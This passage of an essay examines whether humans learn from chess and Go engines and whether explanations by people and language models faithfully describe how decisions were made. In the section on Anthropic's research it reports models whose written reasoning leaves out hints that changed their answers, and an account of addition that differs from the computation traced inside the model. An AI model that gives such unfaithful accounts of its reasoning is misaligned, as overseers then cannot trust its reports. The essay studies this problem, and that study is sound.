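The study had some useful controls. The researchers randomly chose whether each puzzle came before or after the teaching, and they never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. However, no comparison group studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks had. The final test also didn't include puzzles for concepts the player hadn't studied. A player who had merely learned to expect strange, quiet moves would probably have improved on those too.

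Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves of any kind. They reply that elite players routinely look for such moves and should be harder to prime than weaker players. That is plausible, but it is an argument about grandmasters in general, and a few unrelated puzzles in the final test would have been better evidence. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

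### One queen move, described in three ways

In one of the published puzzles, AlphaZero moves White's queen to d2 on move 21. The move looks modest, but in one of AlphaZero's lines it prepares a sacrifice of the b-pawn, next to White's own king. The grandmaster missed it but, after seeing the solution, explained that the queen stops a black knight from coming to e4, protects f4 and will be better placed if White later pushes the b-pawn, a push the player called "not natural".

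The extracted direction contains none of these reasons. It is a list of weights, most of them zero, and we know only how the weighted sum compares between AlphaZero's line and weaker ones. The grandmaster's reasons can't define the concept, because they don't apply to another puzzle for the same direction. In that puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

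The researchers write that the concept shared by the two puzzles "seems to exploit tactical motifs" that use the opponent's weaknesses for strategic or preventive ends, often while improving the player's own pieces. But this description would fit a large share of strong chess moves, and they concede that the common element may not be immediately clear. They also fitted a graph linking the direction to known concepts, and found positive links to White's space and to recapturing. Those links depend partly on how often the concepts occur together, and nobody could use them to find the queen move.

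The grandmaster's comment explains one move well, the researchers' description is too broad to identify the concept, and the graph mostly shows what occurs alongside it. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of the four afterwards. If that gain is real, people may be able to learn from the prototypes without a good description of what the prototypes have in common.

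### What the players may have learned

The higher scores show that the players chose AlphaZero's moves more often, which they could do without using AlphaZero's concept. A description can likewise predict a program's moves without stating its procedure. Suppose a player studies the solutions and decides to reject the most natural attacking move and look for one that improves a badly placed piece. This rule might solve several of the new puzzles, though it would have little to do with a weighted sum in layer 19. It would fail on prototypes where the natural move is right, but the researchers had little chance of noticing this with four puzzles per concept.

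The players' written comments might help to distinguish these cases, because they should show whether a player found the queen move for the wrong reason. Schut and colleagues published only selected comments and no individual solutions, so readers can't check whether players gave better reasons in the final phase or only better moves.

A Lichess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, questions whether the players lacked the concepts, using the bishop puzzle as its example. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, and a grandmaster may well consider the bishop's detour. But to see why it works, a player has to find the queen sacrifice several moves later and judge the resulting position correctly. The players may therefore have missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well. Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness isn't new, and say the novelty lies in what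 AlphaZero's calculations reveal.

This objection explains the low scores before teaching better than the improvement afterwards. A few hours with AlphaZero's solutions are unlikely to make a world-class player much better at calculating. But they could show the player which lines are worth calculating, and chess concepts may mostly help strong players in this way. The researchers similarly suggest that people form habits about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero applies concepts more flexibly. In another prototype, most players would continue an attack against Black's king by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. Players know both plans but would rarely think of the second in that position.

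If this is right, the new concepts may just be mixtures of familiar ones. Schut and colleagues reply that a concept can be related to known ideas and still be new in how it applies to particular positions. This seems fair. A fork is one piece attacking two others at once, and a beginner who understands attacks still has to learn about forks. They add that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, since words are tied to existing ideas. This point is harder to assess, because it means that no resemblance in words could be evidence against a claim of novelty. The claim then depends on the novelty score, and a familiar idea that people seldom play would pass that test.

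### What Go professionals learned from engines

In the teaching phase, the grandmasters saw lines from AlphaZero's search without any explanation in words. Evidence from Go suggests this was sensible. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study the program's moves but had to guess at the reasons for them. The open-source program Leela Zero, available from October 2017, displayed candidate moves, a winning probability for each and the predicted continuation.

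Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, compared play before and after these two dates. They used 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020, and calculated for each

gap = V(position after Leela Zero's move) − V(position after the player's move)

Here V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If Leela Zero's move gives a 55 percent chance and the player's move gives 51 percent, the gap is 4 points. The average gap was about 3.5 points. It hardly changed after AlphaGo's match, but it fell markedly after the release of Leela Zero, mostly within each player's first 50 moves.

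Many things changed in professional Go during those years, so Shin and colleagues also used South Korea's compulsory military service as a natural experiment. Players with access to the programs made significantly better decisions than before, while players in the service, who had no access, did not improve significantly. This makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement. The essayist Henrik Karlsson suggests that superhuman programs can also help people by proving that something is possible. That effect should have started with AlphaGo's victory, though, and as he points out, the change came 18 months later.

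Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. But Leela Zero displays moves and numbers without goals or concepts, much like the search tree that Sadler and Regan printed for AlphaZero. Players could also test any move they liked in Leela Zero and get an answer at once. They may have improved because they could ask about thousands of positions, and not because each answer came with analysis. The analysis and the testing became available with the same release, so the timing of the improvement can't separate their effects.

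The improvement in the early moves could also come from memory. Openings recur, so a player can memorize the program's replies, but positions in the middle of a game are nearly always new. Between about each player's 50th and 140th moves, the gap was much the same after Leela Zero's release as before AlphaGo. If professionals had learned general concepts from the program, they would probably have improved there too, unless those concepts applied only to the opening.

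A smaller gap does not prove understanding, because the gap also shrinks when a player remembers the program's moves or copies them from a screen. An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), used the same measure to detect a professional who had cheated in a match with the help of a program. The grandmasters' puzzles were a better test of understanding because the players had never seen the positions.

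### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, one of the researchers in the AlphaZero study, has argued that people will need new words for concepts like these. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and treat understanding a machine as a problem of communication. They propose new words both for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn.

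Chess players have coined words for similar reasons. In the 1920s, Aron Nimzowitsch used "overprotection" for defending an important square more heavily than seems necessary. He could explain the idea in ordinary words, but the new term made it easier to teach, recognise and argue about. A word for the concept behind the queen and bishop moves might have the same benefits. It would also discourage people from calling the concept "space" or "prophylaxis" and assuming they had understood it.

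However, Nimzowitsch already knew what he meant when he chose the word. People naming AlphaZero's concept would have only the direction and a set of prototypes, and two players who studied the same prototypes might give the name different meanings. Researchers could check this by showing the players new positions, some with a high weighted sum and some with a low one, and asking which of them the name applies to. If the players' answers matched each other and the weighted sums, the players would have learned to recognise AlphaZero's concept, which is more than choosing its moves. In the grandmaster study, researchers asked only for moves and comments.

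Researchers have so far tried new words mainly on language models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2026) add one word to a model's vocabulary and use examples of a concept to train only the list of numbers that represents the word. Including the word in a request can control how much the model flatters the user, how long its answers are or whether they are wrong. These experiments support the idea that a word can pick out a concept inside a model. But people already had the concepts of flattery and length, so these lie in H. People would have to learn the meaning of a word for something in M − H, and the best evidence that they can is still the 11 extra puzzles that four grandmasters solved.

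## What players say about their own moves: people and language models

A grandmaster in Schut and colleagues' study missed AlphaZero's queen move but could list several reasons for it after seeing the solution. Strong players are good at finding such reasons. Psychologists have found that people can be wrong about why they chose something and still explain the choice fluently, so players may be wrong about their own moves too, even though their reasons seem especially trustworthy because they made the decisions themselves. People often expect machines to give the same kind of explanation when they complain that a chess program can't explain its moves.

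### Reasons that an observer could guess

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report a series of small studies of how people explain their own choices. In one, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, so any reason that cited a difference in quality must have been false. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

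In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs, some of which the researchers had designed to prompt a particular answer later. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably had an effect. Their answers were still a poor guide to the pairs' actual influence. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one, more than twice as many students reported it as the pair had probably influenced.

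People also report influences that had no effect. The researchers gave 152 students a distressing scene from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 percent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted almost the same effect.

The agreement between these two groups is central to Nisbett and Wilson's argument. If people could observe how they reach a judgment, they should know something that others can only guess, but their reports matched the guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own choices much as an observer would, by looking for a plausible cause. The explanation is correct when the plausible cause is also the real one. A player who says "I took the queen because nothing defended it" is probably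 right, but a spectator would have given the same explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the position of the stockings may have been only one of several causes, and that some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledge picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They asked their questions seconds or minutes after the choice, so the studies don't show whether people could report more accurately if interrupted in the middle of a decision.

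### Eye movements and a familiar checkmate

Researchers can compare what chess players say they are doing with where they look. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave expert players a position with two winning combinations. One was a five-move checkmate that experienced players know well, in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was a less familiar mate in three. The experts found the familiar mate and said they were looking for a better solution, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar one. When the researchers altered the position so that the familiar mate no longer worked, experts could find the shorter one.

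The players were probably sincere, and "I was looking for something better" may have described their aim correctly, but it described their search poorly. Eye movements are indirect evidence, because a player can look at one square while thinking about another, but they are consistent with the players' failure to find a mate that was within their ability.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of expert and novice players. When the familiar move was good but not the best, the players who chose it kept looking at it, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices rejected it and looked elsewhere. If these results are typical, a player's claim to have looked for alternatives is most doubtful when their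 first idea was already good.

### What thinking aloud can capture

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defend a different kind of report, in which people say their thoughts aloud while they work on a problem. In their model, people hold whatever they are attending to in short-term memory and can put it into words without much disturbing their thinking. When people are asked for their reasons later, they often have to infer an answer because they never attended to the information requested. Ericsson and Simon explain Nisbett and Wilson's results this way. Both pairs of researchers agree that many explanations given afterwards are inferences, but Ericsson and Simon think better methods can avoid the problem.

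One of their examples closely resembles the detergent study. People learn to associate A with C more easily if they have already learned to associate A with B and B with C. In early experiments, people seemed unaware that B had helped them, but the researchers had asked only informal questions at the end. In a later study, Dean and Martin showed people each item straight after the learning and asked exactly what came to mind. Most reported using at least one of the linking words. Fewer did so after ten extra rounds of practice, which suggests that the link had become automatic.

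The effect of practice is a problem for reports by chess masters, who have practiced recognizing patterns for years. A master who thinks aloud may correctly report the lines they calculate but leave out why the first move came to mind. Ericsson and Simon accept that such reports are incomplete. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a record of someone thinking aloud "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

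They also give more weight to specific statements than to general ones. People who say they used subgoals to solve a problem may only be guessing. If they immediately name a particular subgoal that fits the other evidence, they are more likely to be remembering it. By this standard, "I was looking for something better" is weak evidence, and naming the other moves considered would be stronger.

Another way to test a report is to have someone else follow it. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which people learned to sort items and wrote down the rules they were using. Strangers then sorted the items by the written rules, and a week later the writers did too. The writers' second sorting matched the strangers' more closely than it matched their own first one. The writers had evidently known something the first time that they didn't write down, though all the results were fairly similar.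 A recent study of language models applies almost the same test to explanations of chess moves.

### Three ways to produce an explanation

Language models write fluent chess explanations, but what a faithful explanation has to describe depends on which system chose the move.

- *A language model explains a move it chose.* A faithful explanation reports what led the language model to the move.
- *A language model comments on an engine's move.* A faithful comment reports what led the engine to the move, which the language model may know only from the engine's output.
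- *Researchers train one system to play and explain.* A faithful explanation covers everything that contributes to the move, including any engine network inside the system.

Researchers also judge explanations by different standards. They may check whether the move and the statements about the board are correct, whether readers find the text useful, or whether the text faithfully describes how the move was chosen. A commentator who knows nothing about how an engine works can do well on the first two.

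### Recovering a move from its explanation

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, used 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess to study language models that explain their own moves. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and rather old model. It chose a move for each puzzle and explained it in three styles: briefly, with calculations, and as a lesson. Depending on the style, it found the solution in 7 to 9.5 percent of the puzzles, and only 42 to 59 percent of its moves were legal.

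Parfenova then masked the explanations by removing move notation and direct mentions of the move. A second model, the decoder, received the position and the masked explanation and had to name the move. If an explanation gives reasons specific to one move, a decoder should be able to identify it.

When GPT-4.1-mini decoded its own explanations, its first guess was the explained move in 38 to 40 percent of cases and the puzzle's solution in only 6 to 9 percent. The explanations therefore seem to support the moves the model chose, even when those moves are wrong. But GPT-4.1-mini might also choose the same move again from the position alone, which Parfenova did not test. When two other models did the decoding, their first guess was the explained move in only 6 to 10 percent of cases. The masking also left clues, such as mentions of promotion, in 57 percent of the 60 explanations checked.

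Parfenova compared different kinds of input for the two other decoders on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often each decoder's first guess was the move being explained.

| What the decoder saw | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Explanation only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Position and heavily masked explanation | 7.3 | 2.7 |
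| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0 | 73.7 |

The full explanations worked because they usually revealed the move. Masked explanations added at most 2.6 percentage points to the decoder's score from the position alone, which could be chance. The decoders were also unreliable. Given only the position, Llama returned a readable move about half the time, and Qwen did so less often. A person who knew endgames might have learned more from the same text.

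Even a perfect score would not establish that the explanations are faithful, because a reason the model invented after choosing could still point to exactly one move. A faithful reason could also score badly. If a model moved its king to bring it closer to the center, "the king should be more active" would be true but might fit three different moves. The test directly measures whether an explanation fits the move, so Parfenova calls it a behavioral proxy for faithfulness.

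### Explanations from the wrong puzzle

A further experiment tested how explanations affect a model that reads them. Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability to every legal move in the same 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation by GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows how often the correct move was among the three moves Qwen rated most probable.

| Style of explanation | Position only (%) | With heavily masked explanation (%) | With full explanation (%) | With explanation from another puzzle (%) |
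|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 42 | 36 | 36 | 26 |
| Calculation | 40 | 42 | 38 | 22 |
| Lesson | 36 | 36 | 36 | 30 |

The explanations written for the position didn't reliably help Qwen find the correct move. When heavily masked, they put the explained move in the top three 4 to 12 points more often. Explanations from other puzzles put the correct move in the top three less often, by 16 points in the brief style and 18 in the calculation style. In the lesson style, the drop was only 6 points, no more than the difference between styles when Qwen had no explanation.

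So an irrelevant explanation can lead Qwen away from a good move. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations also guide the models that write them, because Qwen read explanations written by GPT-4.1-mini, which had already chosen its moves. A more direct test would change a model's written reasoning before it chooses a move and check whether the move changes accordingly. This would be an intervention on the text, similar to the interventions on Leela's activations.

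Parfenova came closer to such a test with 25 puzzles in which she shifted one king or pawn. The model Mistral-7B changed its move in 96 percent of the altered positions, and most of its wording changed too. But the decoder recovered so few moves in these puzzles that nobody could tell whether the new explanations matched the new decisions.

She also looked at chess vocabulary. In pawn endings, decoders recovered the explained move from 55 percent of the explanations that mentioned an expected idea, such as a passed pawn, and from 26 percent of those that didn't. The moves were correct in 14 percent of cases when the explanation mentioned an expected idea and 11 percent when it didn't. In rook endings, moves were again easier to recover from explanations that mentioned an expected idea, but those moves were correct less often, in 9 percent of cases instead of 14. Explanations with the right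 vocabulary thus fit their moves better, but the moves weren't much better. Part of the effect may come from the masking, which left in words like "promotion" that can identify a move in a pawn ending.

Finally, Parfenova compared the models' explanations with recordings of people talking about chess, including some who thought aloud while solving endgames. People used an average of 4.3 hedging expressions per 50-word excerpt, and the models used 1.5. The people who thought aloud also considered moves, expressed doubts and changed their minds. The comparison is between speech and writing and includes only five human sources, so it is only weak evidence about people and models in general. But the models' explanations read more like arguments for a decision already made than records of how it was made.

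### A system trained to play and explain

GPT-4.1-mini's explanations may be poor only because it plays so badly. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built a much stronger system called QUEEN. It combines one of Leela's networks with a small language model that can read the network's activations. For each position, QUEEN writes an analysis, then gives its best move and the continuation it expects.

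QUEEN learned to write better explanations by repeating four steps.

1. The current version proposes three moves in a position.
2. It writes a separate analysis of the position after each move.
3. Another language model combines the three analyses into one explanation of why the best move is better than the others.
4. If Stockfish's evaluation confirms an improvement, the explanation becomes a training example, from which the next version learns to write such explanations directly from the original position.

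Bhaskar and colleagues compared the final version with two leading general-purpose models.

| Measure | QUEEN | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Lichess rating from 32 games | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 |
| Predicted continuations without a mistake, puzzles (%) | 68.8 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Coverage of relevant alternatives and lines (1 to 5) | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| Correct use of chess concepts (1 to 5) | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |

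The first two measures assess whether the moves are correct. For the others, GPT-5.6-Sol graded the text, including its own, for correctness and thoroughness. These grades perhaps give some idea of how useful a reader would find the explanations. QUEEN plays best of the three but is the least accurate at describing its moves in chess concepts. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that errors about concepts can spread when the system combines its own analyses into new training examples.

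None of the four measures tests faithfulness. The researchers worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's preferred move and attach an explanation afterwards, so they compared the two in 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN disagreed with Leela in 53.8 percent of them. This rules out simple copying, but a system could choose its own move and still make up the reason. Leela's influence is also considerable. QUEEN agreed with it 46.2 percent of the time, while a player choosing at random among the nearly equal moves would agree at most 20 percent of the time, assuming Leela's choice is always one of them.

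QUEEN's training makes its explanations especially hard to interpret. Suppose it writes that a rook move fails because Black can answer with a check. During training, a sentence like this came from a separate analysis of the position after the rook move, but QUEEN no longer runs that analysis when it explains a move in a game. It may have learned to work out the check internally, as AlphaZero's policy learned to imitate a search, or it may have learned what usually appears in explanations of such positions. Researchers could look for the check in its activations, or change the sentence and see whether QUEEN then chooses the rook move.

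A variant of QUEEN began with explanations that the researchers generated from Stockfish's handcrafted terms instead of examples by GPT-5.6-Sol. Over its first four versions, the variant's rating rose from 2115 to 2497, while the original's rose from 1782 to 2346. Both systems became strong players despite starting with different kinds of reasons, so a system's strength is little evidence that the reasons it gives are the ones behind its moves.

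### Commentary from an engine's activations

Commentary on an engine's moves usually starts from the engine's output, such as its top moves and their values. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) also gave a language model the activations of a Leela network. Their system, LLAMIA, converts activations from the network's second-to-last layer into 32 additional inputs to the language model. A comparison system had the same training but received only Leela's output as text.

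A language model scored LLAMIA's commentary on whole games at 0.75 and the text-only system's at 0.40. For comments on single moves, LLAMIA scored 45.8 and the text-only system 33.2 on a measure of words and word pairs shared with human comments. Twelve skilled players compared commentaries by the two systems and preferred LLAMIA's in 72 percent of 180 judgments. They saw a larger difference in insight than in accuracy. These results are good evidence that the activations help produce useful commentary that resembles what people write.

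When Harini and colleagues also shuffled the 32 inputs, most of LLAMIA's advantage disappeared, so its performance depends on what Leela's activations contain. But commentary can draw on information from an engine without correctly explaining why the engine prefers a move. For example, the activations might encode danger to the king even though the evaluation doesn't depend on it, as in the small network described earlier. A language model could then describe the danger correctly but wrongly give it as the reason for the evaluation.

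The choice of layer could cause a similar error. In a smaller Leela network, Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which the second-to-last layer favored the winning move and the final output did not. If the same happens in LLAMIA's network, the commentary could praise a sacrifice that Leela would not play. Training doesn't directly correct this, because it rewards commentary that scores well, whether or not it correctly describes how Leela chose the move. Harini and colleagues claim that their method gives other language models "faithful access" to the engine's expertise, but they mean that less information gets lost on the way, not that the commentary reports what caused a move.

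Some of LLAMIA's statements are easier to check because the system logs its requests to Leela. In about 40 percent of its commentary tasks, LLAMIA mainly worked by trying a move, querying Leela about the new position and comparing the two results. If the commentary mentions a comparison that appears in the log, at least that step took place.

### Carrying the one

To judge whether a model's explanation is faithful, researchers need evidence of what the model did as well as what it wrote. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives a clear example. Researchers followed features through Claude 3.5 Haiku's network to trace how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, while a parallel path worked out the last digit from 6 plus 9, which ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

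When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. Anyone could follow this explanation to get the right answer, so it would pass any test of correctness and probably of usefulness, but it did not describe the computation the researchers had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned its own way of adding.

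The model gave the explanation an observer would have guessed, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson said people do. However, people who ask "how did you get that?" often want to know how to do the sum, and the model may have been answering that question. The tracing method captures only part of a network's computation, but carrying the one was not among the steps it found.

Later models can also leave out what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 percent. The models wrote their reasoning before answering, so it resembled thinking aloud more than an explanation afterwards. It still usually omitted the hint, just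 as the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

Other experiments have had more positive results. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and it almost never reported one when the researchers had added nothing. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model couldn't have guessed it from the conversation. This is better evidence of access to internal states than a plausible explanation is. But the model failed in most trials, and noticing an added concept is much simpler than reporting how it reached a decision.

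Plunkett, Morris and colleagues came closer to the question of what a chess program values in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as apartments, using randomly generated weights for features like natural light and quiet. The models then reported how much weight they gave each feature. These reports matched the weights reasonably well, although the training had included only choices. Further training on accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate, including for decisions outside that training.

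Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from what people usually want in an apartment. They might still have inferred them by simulating a series of choices and checking which options they favored, as an observer would from real choices. Researchers could run a similar experiment in chess by training a language model to choose moves by known weights for activity and material, then asking it which matters more. They would know the correct answer, which nobody yet knows for AlphaZero.

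## Must an explanation match the internal process?

Nobody knows how much weight AlphaZero gives to piece activity, but commentators still explain its moves, and readers find the explanations useful. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a useful explanation must also match the program's internal process. Most write about programs that help decide prison sentences, approve loans or diagnose patients, but their arguments can also be applied to a single chess move.

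Suppose AlphaZero, playing White, has castled queenside and Black has castled kingside. AlphaZero pushes its rook's pawn to h6, where it covers a square next to Black's king, and a commentator explains, "It wants to trap the king." The position is invented, but Sadler and Regan describe many of AlphaZero's pawn moves in much the same way.

### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler model that imitates it.

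1. If a simple explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. So an explanation of a model that people still need must be wrong in some cases.
3. Nobody can tell for certain which cases those are.
4. When a decision could send someone to prison or harm a patient, people shouldn't rely on an explanation that may be wrong.
5. For most such decisions, researchers can build a model that is just as accurate and simple enough to understand directly.
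6. So they should use that model and stop explaining opaque ones.

Her evidence for the fifth step includes COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based only on age and number of past crimes was equally accurate.

The fifth step fails for chess. Stockfish 11 has a readable evaluation, but its developers gained more than 80 Elo points by switching to a neural network, enough to score about 61 percent against the older version. This doesn't refute Rudin, who is writing about high-stakes decisions and whose claim about accuracy mainly concerns data with naturally meaningful features, such as age. She finds interpretability much harder to define for images, but thinks researchers can build some forms of it into a model without losing accuracy.

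The third step is too strong for decisions that a program has already made. Suppose someone proposes the rule "AlphaZero pushes its rook's pawn when the kings have castled on opposite sides", and the rule correctly predicts the move in 90 of 100 positions. Rudin would say that a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust any of them. But once AlphaZero has moved, anyone can see which ten moves the rule failed to predict and stop using it to explain them.

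Her other complaint is harder to answer, because it would apply even if the rule were right every time. She imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." That rule would misdescribe how the first model makes its predictions. Similarly, AlphaZero might push the pawn because its own king no longer needs it for shelter. Having the kings on opposite sides would then predict the push, even though the program wasn't responding to that. Rudin proposes calling such rules "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and she would presumably say the same of the commentator's remark. She would count it as an explanation only if it were faithful to what AlphaZero computes.

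An explanation can also be true but incomplete. "The policy gave the push a probability of 60 percent" may be true, but Rudin objects that statements like this can leave out too much to be useful. She shows two maps of the same photo, one marking the parts that supported the label "Siberian husky" and the other marking the parts that supported "transverse flute", and the maps look essentially the same.

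### Beliefs and aims without the computation

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks that explanations can leave out the computation and still help people judge whether a decision was justified.

1. People usually explain their decisions by saying what they believed and wanted, and others accept this without knowing what happened in their brains.
2. Such an explanation works because it is brief enough to understand and lets others predict what the person would do in similar cases.
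3. A machine that takes over a person's role should meet the same standard, unless there is a relevant difference.
4. So an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is often enough to judge a machine's decision, even if it doesn't represent the computation faithfully.

He points out that if a town council bans tall buildings, residents learn more from its two or three main reasons than they would from scans of the members' brains. Following Dennett, he means that something can play the part of a belief when people interpret a machine, not that machines literally have beliefs. For example, researchers found that an image classifier used the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. People can describe this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf and see at once that it is a bad reason, without knowing how the network detects snow.

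One of Zerilli's examples is weaker. He says that a chess computer justifies a knight move if it reports that the move ranked above all the others. But that is true of every move the computer plays, so no one can predict anything from the report without knowing what the ranking depends on. The commentator's remark about the pawn is better because it can be tested. If AlphaZero wants to trap the king, as the commentator says, it should push the pawn less often when Black's king is on the other side, and it should usually follow the push with other moves against the king. Zerilli would accept the remark if such predictions came true much more often than chance, and at least as often as predictions based on people's explanations of their own decisions.

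Zerilli and Rudin disagree directly about the arrest model. Zerilli grants that naming race as the reason would be somewhat misleading, but thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It would do so only for people like those in the data. If someone changed only the race on a person's file, the score would stay the same, although the explanation implies that it should change. Since Zerilli wants explanations to predict what a system does with unfamiliar inputs, his own standard seems to count against this one. The commentator's remark needs a similar test, on positions where the king is moved but White's pieces stay where they are.

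### The charge of a double standard

In the third premise, Zerilli alleges a double standard. If a grandmaster pushes the pawn and says "I wanted to trap the king", people accept that without examining the grandmaster's brain, so it seems unfair to reject the same explanation for AlphaZero. Psychological evidence that people often guess at their own reasons strengthens the accusation, since the grandmaster's explanation may not describe how they chose the move either.

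The usual reply is that people's minds work in roughly the same way, so a listener can infer much that the grandmaster didn't say. She has presumably checked that the push doesn't lose her queen, and she would recognize the same plan on the other side of the board. The same inferences may fail with a machine. The Go programs that judged ordinary groups of stones better than any professional lost games because they misjudged ring-shaped groups that a strong amateur could handle, and nobody would have expected that of a human champion.

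Zerilli could answer that his standard is prediction, which people can measure for a machine without assuming anything about its psychology. But those measurements only support predictions about the kinds of situations tested. The Go programs, for example, would have passed almost any test on positions from normal games. Zerilli also argues that people can assume good faith, because networks trained to reproduce given answers are too simple to have hidden motives. This seems right for a network that outputs only move probabilities and a value, but it is less reassuring for language models that write their own explanations, because they can leave out what influenced their answers.

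A double standard that asks more of AlphaZero than of a grandmaster isn't unfair to AlphaZero, because standards of explanation protect people such as prisoners, patients and loan applicants. Researchers can also change one connection in a network and run it again, which they can't do with a judge. If that provides a better check, accepting less from people is a poor reason not to use it. Zerilli's argument is more convincing as a warning against rejecting every explanation that doesn't fully describe the computation.

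### Explanations that are false in detail

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends separate explanations in another way. He first states what he considers the best version of the case against them.

1. The explanation doesn't compute the same function as the original model.
2. It doesn't reproduce the original's behavior perfectly.
3. An explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.
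4. So separate explanations don't provide much understanding.

He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientific models often have both faults. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas molecules as if they took up negligible space and never attracted one another. It is only roughly accurate, and only in certain conditions, yet students who learn it understand gases better. One model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These simplifications make it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run.

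Fleisher's main example of an explanation method is LIME, which explains a single decision by making small changes to the input and fitting a simple equation to the results. In an invented example, someone applies this method to the pawn push by varying two facts about the position and recording the policy's probability for the move.

| Black's king | White rook behind the pawn | Policy's probability (%) | Simple equation (%) |
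|---|---|---|---|
| King's side | Yes | 60 | 55 |
| King's side | No | 30 | 35 |
| Queen's side | Yes | 15 | 20 |
| Queen's side | No | 5 | 0 |

The equation adds 35 points if Black's king is on the king's side and 20 points if a rook stands behind the pawn. It is wrong in every row, and the network doesn't reach its probabilities by adding two numbers. But it correctly indicates that both facts matter and that the king matters more. It also leaves out Black's other pieces, which indicates that they are unimportant here, just as the gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules.

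Fleisher allows only some falsehoods. He says that if a bank tells an applicant it refused a loan because of low income, income must really have driven the decision. So an explanation can be wrong about how the factors combine, but not about which factors mattered. By this standard, he could accept "It wants to trap the king" if the king's position really drives the program's choice of move, even if nothing in the program corresponds to wanting. He would reject the race explanation that Zerilli considers valuable.

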